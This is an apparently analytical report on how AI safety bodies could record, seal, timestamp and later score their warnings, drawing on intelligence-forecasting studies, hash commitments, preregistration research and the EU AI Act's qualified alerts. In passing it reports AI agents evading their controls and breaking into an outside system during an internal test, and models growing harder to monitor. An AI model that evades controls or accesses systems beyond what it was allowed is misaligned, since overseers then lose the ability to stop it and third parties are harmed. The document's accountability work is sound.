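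Newer information explains at most part of the market's advantage. The market's questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so it could have benefited from later news, but its advantage was smallest when the delay was longest. When readers adjusted their estimates for current events, their error fell only to 0.394.

The readers themselves are a more serious problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had largely tested the readers' opinions instead of the reports. He calculated Brier scores for all their forecasts:

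| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimates, adjusted for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers did about as well as the market. They did slightly better after reading the reports, though this could be chance. They did worst when they had to infer what the reports implied. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied, and took this as a sign that they had substituted one for the other.

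That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two sets of forecasts about the same events should agree to some extent even if the readers copied the reports faithfully. Stastny and Lehner had instead tested whether a reader whose own forecast was high also tended to read the report as higher than other readers did. This happened in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so personal opinion did affect the readings, but perhaps less than the reports themselves did.

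The study supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. The market beat the reports as five readers understood them, but nobody knows whether it would have beaten the analysts who wrote them. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to analysts and to the market, with some analysts answering in numbers from the start. The readers' confusion is a flaw in the experiment, but it also matters to policymakers, who have to read the reports too and can make little use of an accurate judgment if they cannot tell what it is.

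*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces the origin of the common belief that "superforecasters", amateurs with excellent records, beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Part of that gap arose because the comparison used different methods to combine each group's forecasts.

### What AI safety bodies can copy

The easiest lesson to apply is to write down a probability. An evaluator who says a new model "could" help someone attack a power grid may mean 5% or 60%, and after an attack each reader will assume whichever figure suits them. An evaluator reluctant to publish numbers could at least record them internally, as the Canadian unit did, though outside readers still wouldn't know which figure was meant.

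A body also needs to record routine judgments as well as dramatic ones. If it makes 20 forecasts at 70%, then even with perfect calibration 10 to 18 may come true, so its record could look excellent or poor by luck. With 500 such forecasts, the share that comes true will probably fall between about 66% and 74%. Few bodies will issue 500 warnings of disaster, but an evaluator could easily forecast which tests a new model will pass, whether users will get past its safeguards within a month, or whether a developer will fix a reported flaw by a given date. Someone should rate the difficulty of these questions before the answers are known, and the body should report serious warnings separately so that readers can still see a missed catastrophe among hundreds of easy successes.

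A standing score would also make reviews less erratic. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes "accountability ping-pong", in which critics attack an agency for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm. Each time, the agency tries not to repeat its latest mistake. This changes how readily it warns but doesn't make it better at telling real threats from false ones.

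The imaginary body that gave 20 problems a 30% chance and the other 80 a 5% chance warned only about the first 20, and caught 6 of the 10 problems that occurred. If critics blamed it for missing the other four, it might warn about 20 more, chosen at random from the remaining 80. It could then expect one more hit and 19 more false alarms. Its sensitivity would rise from 60% to 70%, but its precision would fall from 30% to about 18%, and the next critics would complain about false alarms. Its underlying probabilities, and therefore its AUROC of 0.72, would not change. A reviewer with those figures could see that the body needed to improve its evidence or methods rather than to warn more or less often.

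A running record would have helped Elazar too. No attack came in May, but that did not refute a forecast that one might. If his colleagues had been able to see how often his past estimates were right, they could have better judged whether to trust him in October.

Agencies have nevertheless been slow to score their forecasts. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many intelligence professionals would rather critically review a report's reasoning than measure its accuracy. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being right. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials about why crowd forecasts such as the prediction market's had not been used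 in American intelligence reports. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics, 56% lack of interest, and 48% doubts about how well the method worked. An AI company or institute that sets up a scoring system may meet the same resistance, especially from staff whose past warnings have never been scored.

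## How can a body prove what it warned about and when?

Mandel and Barnes could score the Canadian analysts because their unit had kept its original reports, with numerical probabilities for most of its forecasts. An AI safety body that wants outsiders to trust its record has to show that it has not changed its old warnings or their dates. It has a motive to alter them, since an earlier or more precise warning earns more credit.

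### A public report with a date

The simplest proof is a dated report on the body's own website, which anyone can read and developers can act on. But the body can later edit the page without telling anyone, or delete it if the warning turns out to be wrong, and readers have to trust the body about the date.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes inventors who wrote daily entries in notebooks with sewn, numbered pages and regularly had a notary stamp them. The notary was an independent witness, and tampering with paper tends to leave traces. Someone can change a digital file without leaving a trace, so an independent witness matters more for digital records.

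Anyone who keeps a dated copy of a warning can later confirm what it said and when. In May 2026, Anthropic launched a web page that counts the security flaws its AI models have found in other people's software. The next day Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the page's figure of 1,596 disclosed flaws on a public mailing list. By 2 November the figure on the page was 5,087, but anyone can still check the May figure in the list's archive, which Anthropic does not control. A body can get the same protection by depositing each report with a library or web archive on the day it comes out, which is enough for most public warnings.

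### Sealing a confidential warning

Suppose an evaluator finds signs that a company's AI agents may leak users' passwords, but its contract forbids it to say so for a year. The evaluator can still publish a *hash commitment*, a short code that fixes the text of its warning without revealing it. The code, or hash, comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a code of fixed length. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or find two files with the same hash.

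The evaluator would take five steps:

1. It writes the warning in a file. For example: "By 31 December 2027, agents built on model M will have exposed users' passwords in at least one publicly confirmed case. Probability: 30%."
2. It adds a long random string to the file.
3. It runs the file through the hash function, which might produce a code of 64 letters and digits.
4. It publishes the code and keeps the file secret.
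5. When it is free to speak, it publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and compare the codes.

Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, so the evaluator cannot change 30% to 60% after a leak and still match the original code. It also cannot prove what it committed to if it has lost the file or saved it with an extra space.

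The random string stops other people from guessing the text. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents forecast the answers to prediction-market questions and keep their forecasts sealed until the entry deadline has passed. Each probability is a whole number from 0 to 10,000, in hundredths of a percent. If an agent sealed only this number, a rival could hash all 10,001 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matched. The agents therefore add a random string with about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

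A short warning written to a template is nearly as easy to guess. With 50 companies, 200 kinds of harm, 101 whole-number percentages and 365 deadlines, there are about 369 million possible warnings. A computer testing a million a second would try them all in about six minutes.

Anthropic's web page also has a public ledger, in which Anthropic (2026) lists hashes of its findings while the software's maintainers work on fixes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a technical file that describes the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The listed contents don't include a random string. Leaving one out probably does little harm here, because a stranger could hardly guess every word of such a file, but it would be a serious mistake with a one-sentence warning, which would be easier to guess.

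Cryptographers call the two guarantees hiding and binding, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains. Hiding means that the code reveals nothing about the text, and binding means that nobody can later produce a different text that matches the code. Binding depends on publishing the whole code. If the evaluator published only the first 12 characters of a 64-character hexadecimal code, it could write two opposite warnings and vary their random strings until the shortened codes matched. This would take about 34 million tries, or about half a minute at a million tries a second. With all 64 characters, it would take more than 10³⁸ tries.

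### Proving the date

A hash has no date of its own, so posting it on the body's own website brings back the earlier problem. Anthropic wrote in its *Disclosure ledger* in May that it published each hash "immediately as proof of possession". By November it was more cautious about the dates, writing that the commitment date "comes from our records" and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

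Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in only two batches by September. The ledger's reveal date for a finding was not the day the finding became public there. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date of the first independent copy that contains the hash, though none of this suggests that Anthropic back-dated findings to gain credit.

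A *trusted timestamp* is a statement by an outside service that a file existed by a given time. Haber and Stornetta began with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that receives a document, records the date and keeps a copy. The service could read the document, lose it, or conspire with the client to record a false date. The client can keep the text private by sending only its hash. The service adds the date and time, attaches a digital signature that only it can produce, and returns the result, so it doesn't need to keep records that could be lost. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out a standard format for these requests and replies.

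Readers still have to trust the timestamping service not to lie. One of two solutions Haber and Stornetta proposed is to link the timestamps in a chain, so that each certificate contains data from the one before. The service cannot add a back-dated document to the chain, because it has already issued the later certificates that would have to refer to that document. To cheat, it would have to forge a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious checker would follow.

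Their other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects, in effect at random, which members of a large group must sign and date it. If a tenth of the members were willing to lie and the hash selected 20 people, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes to find one that selected only liars. A network of universities and AI evaluators could work this way if enough of them answered promptly.

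The company Surety has used a chain of hashes since 1995 and has printed the latest hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). A forger would have to alter other people's copies of the newspaper.

A body with many warnings can put them in an *append-only log*, a list whose entries it cannot change or remove without leaving evidence. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) showed how arranging hashes in a tree reduces the storage and computation that timestamps need. The body hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the body shows the few hashes that combine with it on the way to the root. For a log of 7,349 entries, the length of Anthropic's ledger in November,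 it would need to show at most 13 hashes. Anyone who saved an earlier root can also check that the current log still contains every earlier entry.

A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so the root must appear somewhere the operator does not control. Two draft internet specifications from September 2026 do this. *VTL* (2026) closes the log at regular intervals, gives each segment a serial number and a link to the previous one, and sends its hash to a timestamp service. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026) records the hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, which no single authority controls.

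| Method | What it proves | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dated page on the body's own site | What the page contains today | The publisher, for the date and any earlier wording |
| Outside copy of a public page | What the page contained on the day of the copy | Whoever holds the copy |
| Hash commitment | The opened text is the one behind the published hash | The hash function, and someone else for the date |
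| Signed timestamp | The hash existed by the stated time | The timestamp service |
| Linked timestamps or a printed hash | The same, even if the service is dishonest | That outsiders kept the other certificates or the newspaper |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since an earlier root | That outsiders saved earlier roots and compare them |

All the cryptographic methods depend on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta note that if someone breaks it, even old timestamps come into doubt. A body can prevent this by timestamping its old certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken. This matters for warnings with long deadlines, especially now that AI systems help to find flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026) reports that one of its models helped to find attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a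 weakened version of the AES cipher. These are not hash functions, and the attacks don't affect systems in use.

### Revealing only the winners

A body can follow all these procedures and still mislead people by choosing which warnings to open. Suppose it seals 20 warnings, each with an independent 10% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 44 warnings, it would be 99%. On average, two of the 20 will come true, and the body can open only those and never mention the rest.

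A body can even guarantee that one of its warnings will be correct by sealing a separate note for each possible outcome. If there are ten leading developers, it can seal ten notes, each naming a different one as the next to suffer a serious break-in. Whichever of them is next, one note will have named it correctly and will carry a genuine timestamp.

A body should publish the total number of warnings it has sealed, so that readers can tell if it reveals only the ones that came true. Two correct warnings look like foresight if it sealed only two, but they are what luck would produce if it sealed 20. It should number the warnings so that any gaps are visible. It should also file them all under its own name, because otherwise it could spread its guesses across 20 aliases and later claim only the most accurate one.

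*Foresight Arena* shows how hard it is to prevent selective reporting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov allow each agent one sealed forecast per round and write that no one can selectively report an agent's record. But anyone with a suitable cryptocurrency address can register an agent, so one developer could enter 20 agents and advertise only the best. The paper also sets no penalty for an agent that never opens its forecast. Its published results come from a simulation that does not test whether real participants would exploit these gaps.

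The body should also have to open every entry on a date fixed when it lodged the entry. A scorer can enforce this rule by counting any warning still sealed after that date as a false alarm. The body that opened two hits and hid 18 failures would then have a precision of 10%, the same as if it had opened all 20.

Anthropic's experience shows how such deadlines can slip. When the company announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) listed 15 hashes of documents about undisclosed flaws and ways to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that ten findings in Anthropic's later ledger were still sealed after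 its usual 90-day deadline. Garrity also noted that the policy allowed extensions and let Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. There can be good reasons to delay publishing an unfixed flaw, but a body that can extend its own deadlines can also keep its failed warnings sealed.

Withdrawals create another gap. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,650 duplicates in November, together 28% of the ledger. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, judges that some of VulnCheck's wider criticism misreads Anthropic's figures but cites the same counts. Anthropic never removes a hash, so the total stays accurate, but if it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the hash and the commitment date. That is reasonable when a reported software flaw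 turns out to be a mistake. A body that issues warnings should have to reveal withdrawn entries too, because otherwise it could hide any warning that was about to fail by withdrawing it.

Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company hash every document it produces in a day, add the hashes to a log and timestamp the log. By the time anyone knows which documents matter, they can't be changed without detection, and if one is missing, its hash is still in the log. A safety body could log every concern its staff raise in the same way, including those it decides not to publish, which would make it harder to present only the warnings that proved right.

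If opening every warning would be dangerous, readers can ask the body to open a random sample. The commitment service nocherry selects the entries an owner must open using random numbers drawn after the entries are in place. Opening five of 20 warnings would give only a rough idea of the hit rate, but the body could not choose which five.

### What a valid timestamp leaves open

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". A timestamp on "AI will cause serious harm" is just as valid as one on a warning that names a system, a failure and a deadline. (How to word an entry so that someone can score it is a separate matter.)

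A timestamp doesn't prove that a warning was well founded or original. If the file contains a probability of 30%, the timestamp proves that someone had written that number by that date, not that they had evidence for it. A body could also copy a concern from another group's report, seal it and later present it as its own. If the other group never timestamped its report, the copy might even have the earliest timestamp. Anyone judging who was first therefore has to search what others had published by the date of the timestamp.

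A timestamp does not show that a warning reached anyone who could act on it. Until it does, a sealed file is only a private forecast. Suppose a body seals a concern on 1 March, sends it to the developer on 1 May, and the problem becomes evident on 1 June. The body made its forecast 92 days early but gave the developer only 31 days' warning.

The body needs a receipt for its warning, ideally a dated and signed reply that includes the hash of the warning's text. Anthropic, for example, counts acknowledgements separately from reports. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, or 71%. An unanswered report may still have been useful, but the sender cannot show that anyone read it.

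### Warnings that are too sensitive to publish

Some concerns are dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker more than it helps the public. Other concerns rest on information that an evaluator received under a confidentiality agreement. Sealing a concern protects both kinds of information, but it also keeps the warning from everyone who could prevent the harm. A body that knew of a serious danger and published only a hash would have protected its reputation but not the people at risk.

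*Staged disclosure* is the best reply to this objection. The body publishes the hash and immediately gives the full text to someone who can act on it, such as the developer or a regulator. It may also leave a copy with an escrow holder, an independent party that releases the text under agreed conditions. The public learns more in stages. In Anthropic's ledger, readers first see only a hash and a date. Once the report has gone to the maintainer, they also see its status, severity ratings and discovery date. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends.

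An escrow holder can also prevent a body from revealing only some of its warnings, because the holder can count the entries and open them on the agreed date even if the body objects. The hash is public, so readers would notice if either the holder or the body substituted another text.

This arrangement has drawbacks. Each additional copy of a dangerous text could leak, and the holder can read it indefinitely. The recipient also needs staff who can judge the warnings. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate findings by November. A regulator with a small team and a few hundred technical warnings could easily leave the important one unread, and that warning would then do no good even though its sender had a receipt.

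Confidentiality agreements are harder to work around. An evaluator may have no right to show a regulator what it found, so it has to negotiate that right before testing begins, when it does not yet know what it will find. Even a bare hash can reveal something, because if an evaluator known to be testing one company's model publishes one, people will guess that it has found a problem. Publishing a single root every month, whether or not there are new entries, would hide the timing. The body could then publish the number of entries once a year, though readers would not have an up-to-date count.

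Software flaws are also an unusually easy case, because publishing a report does much less harm once the maintainer has released a fix and users have had time to install it. That gives a natural date for opening the report. A warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have no such date. The escrow holder could announce only whether the warning came true, but readers would then have to trust the holder's judgment as well as its honesty.

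## What must a recorded concern contain to be scored later?

A timestamp proves when a body wrote a warning, but nobody can later tell whether a vague warning came true. Medical researchers and psychologists have a similar problem with experiments, because a researcher who decides what to look for after seeing the data will usually find something. Their remedy is *preregistration*, which means publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data.

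### What preregistration prevents

A typical plan lists the hypothesis, the main outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test. Fixing these in advance makes it harder to try one analysis after another until a result looks significant (*p-hacking*), or to stop collecting data when the results happen to look favorable. It also exposes *HARKing* ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which is presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted.

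A safety body that searches its old reports after an incident and presents the closest sentence as a forecast is doing much the same thing as HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). A warning without a deadline is like an experiment that researchers stop when the results happen to look good, because the body can wait until something fits the warning.

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, and null results became more common afterwards. This is consistent with an effect of registration,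 but other things about trials also changed over those decades.

In psychology, the evidence is mixed on whether preregistered studies report fewer positive results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, though these had larger samples. Three earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration (64% against 79%, 44% against 96%, and 48% against 66%). But all three included registered reports, in which reviewers check the plan before the researchers collect data.

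Outside scrutiny may therefore matter more than registration itself. Wiseman and Watt (2026) make this argument in *Study preregistration*, using a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its managers review every plan to test a hypothesis and have asked for changes to almost all of them. Once testing starts, researchers cannot change or withdraw a plan. Studies supported 16% of the hypotheses registered there, compared with 46.6% of those in unregistered studies from the same journals.

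Watt helped launch the registry. The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. Of the 53 plans, 13 belonged to studies that had stopped early or not yet reported, so some failures may be missing. If psychic abilities do not exist, sound tests should succeed only about 5% of the time, which suggests that registration did not remove every flaw.

### Plans that researchers did not follow

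Researchers do not always keep to the plans they register. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined data from 89 articles, nearly all about medicine, and estimated that in 29% to 37% of studies, at least one main outcome in the publication differed from the registered one. In one case, researchers registered sharpness of vision at six months as their outcome but reported the share of people who became short-sighted over three years. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed such changes, so the number of undisclosed changes is unknown.

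The timing of a measurement is easy to change. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in digestive and liver medicine, and the time of assessment had changed in 32 of those 76. A safety body could also quietly move a warning's deadline.

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked whether 27 psychology studies with preregistration badges had followed their plans. Two followed them completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it. The team had to exclude 11 more plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing.

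When reviewers reasonably doubted whether a study had departed from its plan, they counted it as faithful. This was fair to the researchers, but it made a loose plan easier to keep than a precise one. Vague warnings have the same advantage unless the scorer refuses to count them.

Some registered trial plans had no value from the start. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* looked at 559 trials and found that researchers had registered 92 only after the study was complete. Another 74 had no clear main outcome in the registry.

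### Plans for predictive models and AI agents

In 2023, Jake Hofman and four colleagues proposed a form of preregistration for predictive models. Jessica Hullman, one of the five, explains in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that researchers fill in a form in two stages. Before training a model, they write down what they want to predict, which data and measures they will use, and which simpler methods they will compare the model with. After training, but before they look at the test data, they record the final method.

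Hullman gives an example of how the definition of an outcome affects how predictable it appears. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A warning body can likewise affect how accurate its warnings appear when it decides how much damage makes an incident "serious".

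Six doctoral students tried the form. Hullman and her colleagues then asked the students what else they might have tried if their test results had been disappointing. Although the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration, three students described steps such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, which would have spoiled the test if unreported. Hullman concludes that preregistration remains an "honor system".

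Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that such experiments need stricter plans because researchers can rerun them for pennies. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, so a researcher could report any of these results by choosing the version. A safety evaluator can choose prompts in the same way. If a model misbehaved only on the fiftieth prompt the evaluator tried, anyone reading the warning needs to know about the other 49.

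Exploratory work is harder to plan. One of the six students realised that he could hardly have preregistered his earlier research, which looked for unknown behaviours in language models. Much safety testing is also exploratory, because testers are looking for things they haven't thought of.

Vaccaro would let researchers explore if they label the results as exploratory. The parapsychology registry does this too. It holds 53 plans for testing hypotheses and 45 exploratory ones, and it asks for much less detail in the exploratory plans. A safety body could log odd observations without a probability or deadline, as long as it does not later count them as warnings. Once it can say what it fears, it can file a full entry, and the lead time should run from that date.

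### One vague warning, rewritten

"Agents may behave unpredictably" is a typical safety warning that nobody can score. A warning of "loss of control" would be much clearer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies that term when people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Two fair judges could still disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified, because OpenAI's agents evaded their controls but people eventually stopped them.

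The table gives ten fields that a full entry needs, with an invented example that a body might lodge on 15 December 2026.

| Field | Question | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What would happen? | An AI agent gets past a login or other access control on a computer system that belongs to someone other than its operator. The owner had not allowed this, and nobody had told the agent to do it. |
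| Systems covered | Which AI systems count? | Agents that customers of any AI company are using. Tests by developers or evaluators do not count. |
| Period | When must it happen? | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | How likely is it? | 20% |
| Evidence held | What did the body know when it wrote the entry? | Agents broke into outside systems during developers' tests in 2026. The body searched public incident reports and found no confirmed case involving a customer's agent. |
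| Evident date test | Whose knowledge sets the evident date? | That of the general public. The date is the first day on which anyone could read a confirmed account of such a case. |
| Resolution rule | What proof is enough? | The system's owner, the agent's operator, the developer or a public authority confirms the case by 30 June 2028. |
| Judge | Who decides? | Two named security investigators with no ties to the body, and a third if they disagree |
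| Conditions | What would make the entry void? | A legal ban that keeps such agents off the market for more than three months of 2027 |
| Failure | What counts against the body? | No confirmed case by 30 June 2028. A case also fails if the judges cannot tell whether a person gave the order. |

The deadline for proof is six months after the end of the period because companies can be slow to disclose incidents. Without that gap, the entry would fail if an agent broke into a system in December and the owner announced it in January.

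The evidence field lets a scorer check whether the body had grounds for its warning, and whether a developer's engineers had already told it about the problem. If the judges find a confirmed case from before 15 December that the body's search missed, the warning was late because the problem was already evident.

The last field prevents unclear results from disappearing. Mandel and Barnes had to decide afterwards how to treat the Canadian forecasts that had no clear outcome, whereas here the body accepts in advance that doubtful cases count against it. (Conditions become harder to write when the warning itself may lead someone to prevent the harm, which is a separate problem.)

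The following events show how the judges would apply the entry:

| Later event | Does it satisfy the entry? |
|---|---|
| In March 2027, a customer's coding agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a supplier's server without permission. The supplier confirms this in May. | Yes |
| In November 2027, a shopping agent gets into strangers' accounts at an online shop without being told to. The shop confirms this in April 2028. | Yes, because the proof arrives before the deadline |
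| A developer's unreleased model breaks into another company during a test. | No, because no customer was using it |
| A criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, and it does. | No, because a person gave the order |
| An agent deletes its own operator's database. | No, because the database belongs to the operator |
| A newspaper quotes an unnamed employee about a break-in that nobody ever confirms. | No, because the proof is too weak |

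The original warning would arguably fit most of these events, and would also fit an agent booking the wrong hotel. The new entry would exclude the Hugging Face break-in even if it happened again in 2027, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test.

Even this wording leaves unclear whether "other access control" includes the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. If it does, the event could be far more common than 20% implies. The body should settle such questions before the period begins. The parapsychology registry's experience suggests that an outside reviewer will find such questions in almost every entry.

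### Updates and withdrawals

A body should revise its view when it learns something new, and a registry should make that easy. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* found that about 45% of psychologists who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage the study's credibility. About 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. People who expect to be punished for changing a plan openly have a reason to hide the change. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes that departures from a plan can improve the research, provided the researchers report them.

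The simplest rule is never to overwrite an entry. Each update gets its own date, number and reason, and earlier versions stay on record. Suppose the body raises its forecast from 20% to 60% on 1 June 2027 after hearing of a near miss, and a confirmed case becomes public on 1 September. The original forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and the update has 0.16. The scorer should report both, with lead times of 260 days for the original and 92 days for the update. If the body could replace the old number, readers would see a 60% forecast that seemed to date from December.

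The same problem occurs in medicine. Of the 89 articles in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies*, 29 compared publications with the original registration, 15 used the latest version, and 35 did not report which version they used. Comparisons with the latest version tended to show fewer changes, though this may be due to chance. Anyone scoring an AI warning should therefore start with its first version.

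A withdrawn warning should also stay in the registry, with the date and reason for the withdrawal. If the body withdraws its warning in June and the event happens in September, the body should not get credit for a timely warning, because it had already told people they could stop worrying. If the event never happens, the warning should still count as a false alarm, perhaps with a note that the body corrected itself.

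### The EU's qualified alerts

The European Union's AI Act includes an official procedure for warning about AI models. The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under *Article 90*, as presented in the Commission's online guide to the Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

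An alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts, name a contact at the company that provides the model, and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for the panel's alerts. Article 18 requires the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60. It also requires a secure online system through which the panel can send, withdraw, correct, modify and close alerts. Under Article 19, the AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to use its powers, such as requesting information or evaluating the model. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers.

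| Field | Does a qualified alert have to include it? |
|---|---|
| Event | Partly, through the facts and reasons |
| Systems covered | Yes, in effect, because the alert concerns a particular model |
| Period | No |
| Probability | No |
| Evidence held | Yes |
| Evident date test | No |
| Resolution rule | No |
| Judge | No. The AI Office decides whether to act, not whether the panel was right |
| Conditions | No |
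| Failure | No. A closed alert means only that the Office took no measures |

The procedure exists to start investigations, and an alert can do that without including a prediction. But if alerts give no probability or deadline, nobody will be able to say in 2030 how good the panel's judgment was. The system must also allow alerts to be changed and withdrawn, but neither article requires it to keep the earlier versions.

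It is unclear whether the public would see any of this. Article 12 of the regulation does not list alerts among the things the panel's secretariat must publish. It does list "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), those tasks include alerting the AI Office under Article 90, so an alert is arguably an opinion that the secretariat must publish unless an exception applies.

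The regulation doesn't settle the point, since it sometimes mentions alerts separately from the panel's other tasks. No provision plainly requires any alert to be published, but if the panel holds a hearing to gather evidence for an alert, the hearing's conclusions must be public.

The panel could fix much of this without a new law. Article 90 lets it include any information it considers relevant in an alert, so it could add a probability, a time period and a test for whether the risk was real. Article 18 also lets the panel set more specific procedures in its own rules, if the secretariat agrees. For alerts it cannot yet publish, it could release a hash of the text and publish the text later.

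The panel is still at an early stage. The European Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they held their second regular meeting on 23 November. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published two days later, reports that members discussed the scope of their first work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the year's incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

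The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, and the public record so far contains nothing to score. The panel may not have issued one, but the omission is weak evidence of that because the rules may not require alerts to be published.

### Precise entries and surprises

A precise entry can fail to cover the harm its writers feared. A body that warned only about customers' agents would get no credit if a developer's test model shut down a hospital in 2027, although anyone who had read the warning might have been better prepared. Broad entries avoid this problem but are too easy to satisfy. Similarly, companies' risk disclosures matched more incidents when Allmendinger and colleagues widened the categories.

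A body can combine the two by nesting its entries, so that each level is a special case of the one above:

| Level | Event in 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI agent causes a confirmed security breach that nobody intended | 90% |
| 2 | The breach is a break-in to a system that belongs to an outsider | 70% |
| 3 | A customer was using the agent (the full entry above) | 20% |
| 4 | The agent got in with a password it had found during another task | 10% |

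The probabilities should never rise from one level to the next, because every event that satisfies level 4 also satisfies the other three. A registry can reject entries in which they do. Each level needs its own resolution rule, although most of the fields will be the same.

If a developer's test model breaks into another company, levels 1 and 2 come true and levels 3 and 4 do not. The record would accurately show that the body expected break-ins but thought a customer's agent was unlikely to be responsible. The body would earn little credit for level 1, because an event with a 90% chance surprises hardly anyone. The scorer should count the four levels as a single warning, because otherwise one break-in with a stolen password would give the body four hits.

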